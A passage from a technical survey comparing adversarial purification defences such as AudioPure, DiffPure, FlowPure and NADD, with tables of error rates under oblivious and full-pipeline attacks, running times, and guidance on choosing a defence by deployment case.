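The table gives equal error rates in percent, so lower is better. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person. Both attacks use 50 steps of MI-FGSM.

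| Purifier | Clean | Oblivious attack | Full-pipeline attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | – |
| AudioPure | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 |
| Plain random noise | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 |
| Learned noise, one step | 1.75 | 4.45 | 11.15 |
| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 |

Plain noise matches AudioPure when the attacker ignores the purifier, but its error rate is four times as high as AudioPure's when the attacker takes the purifier into account. The denoising therefore matters more than the oblivious test suggests. It may remove part of the attack, or it may only make the gradient harder to use. Bai and colleagues do not describe averaging the gradient over several noise draws, which would help distinguish these explanations. The same doubt applies to the learned noise, though it clearly harms clean recordings less than AudioPure does.

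### Running time

These measurements come from different machines and inputs, so only times within the same group are comparable. The CIFAR-10 times include classification.

| Input and hardware | Defence | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 CIFAR-10 images, RTX 3090 | Classifier alone | 0.01 |
| | ADBM | 0.67 |
| | FlowPure | 1.20 |
| | DiffPure | 1.33 |
| | GDMP | 3.18 |
| One ImageNet image, H100 | NADD | 1.08 |
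| | DiffPure | 4.13 |
| | Lee and Kim, eight rounds | 46.98 |
| One second of speech, L40S | Learned noise | 0.014 |
| | AudioPure | 0.050 |

Repeated calls to the network take most of the time, so the number of steps matters more than the type of model. Nguyen and colleagues describe NADD as 47 times faster than the previous best method, but the times they report give a factor of about 43. NADD is about four times as fast as DiffPure. A robust classifier needs no purification step, and a purifier such as APE-GAN or NRP needs only one pass through its network.

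### Choosing by case

If the attacker can obtain the weights and the owner can retrain the classifier, adversarial training is the safer choice on present evidence, at least for per-pixel attack budgets. Collaert and colleagues concluded that it remains more effective than purification in this situation, even though they were proposing a purifier. Many diffusion purifiers use pretrained models that anyone can download, so keeping the classifier secret protects them less than it might seem.

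If the classifier is fixed, the defense has to be a purifier. A diffusion purifier is the better choice if attackers are likely to know about it, since 40% accuracy is still far better than zero. But 40% is too low for a system where a single wrong label does serious harm. If attackers are unlikely to know about the purifier, MAEP or the direct version of FlowPure is better because it does less damage to clean images.

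When one purifier has to serve several tasks, a diffusion model has an advantage because, like NRP, it does not depend on the downstream system. Adversarial training would have to be repeated for each task. But DiffPure's larger changes to the image may hurt tasks that rely on fine detail, so clean performance needs checking on every task.

The direct version of FlowPure suits a narrow, known threat, such as a published attack tool run unmodified. For unfamiliar attacks, a purifier based on random noise is better. DiffPure, which uses random noise, kept about 89% accuracy under both kinds of oblivious attack in the FlowPure table.

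Applications with little time per image, such as live video, need a robust classifier or a purifier that runs in a single pass, because even NADD takes a second or more per ImageNet image. A system that handles a few uploads a minute could use diffusion.

**Training data are scarce.** A diffusion model needs many clean images of the right kind but, unlike adversarial training, no labels. Training on attacks can also be slow. Training FlowPure's version for the Carlini and Wagner attack took 5.52 seconds per batch for 300,000 batches, or about 19 days on one graphics processor. Preparing the attacked images once and reusing them would shorten this.

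*ZeroPur* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is an option when no training data is available. It adjusts the image until the classifier's features resemble those of a blurred copy, then pushes the features further in the same direction. This needs no extra model, but it needs the classifier's gradients, so it cannot protect a classifier that only returns labels. It also optimises each input, and several purifiers that do this lost most or all of their apparent benefit when Croce and colleagues attacked them directly.
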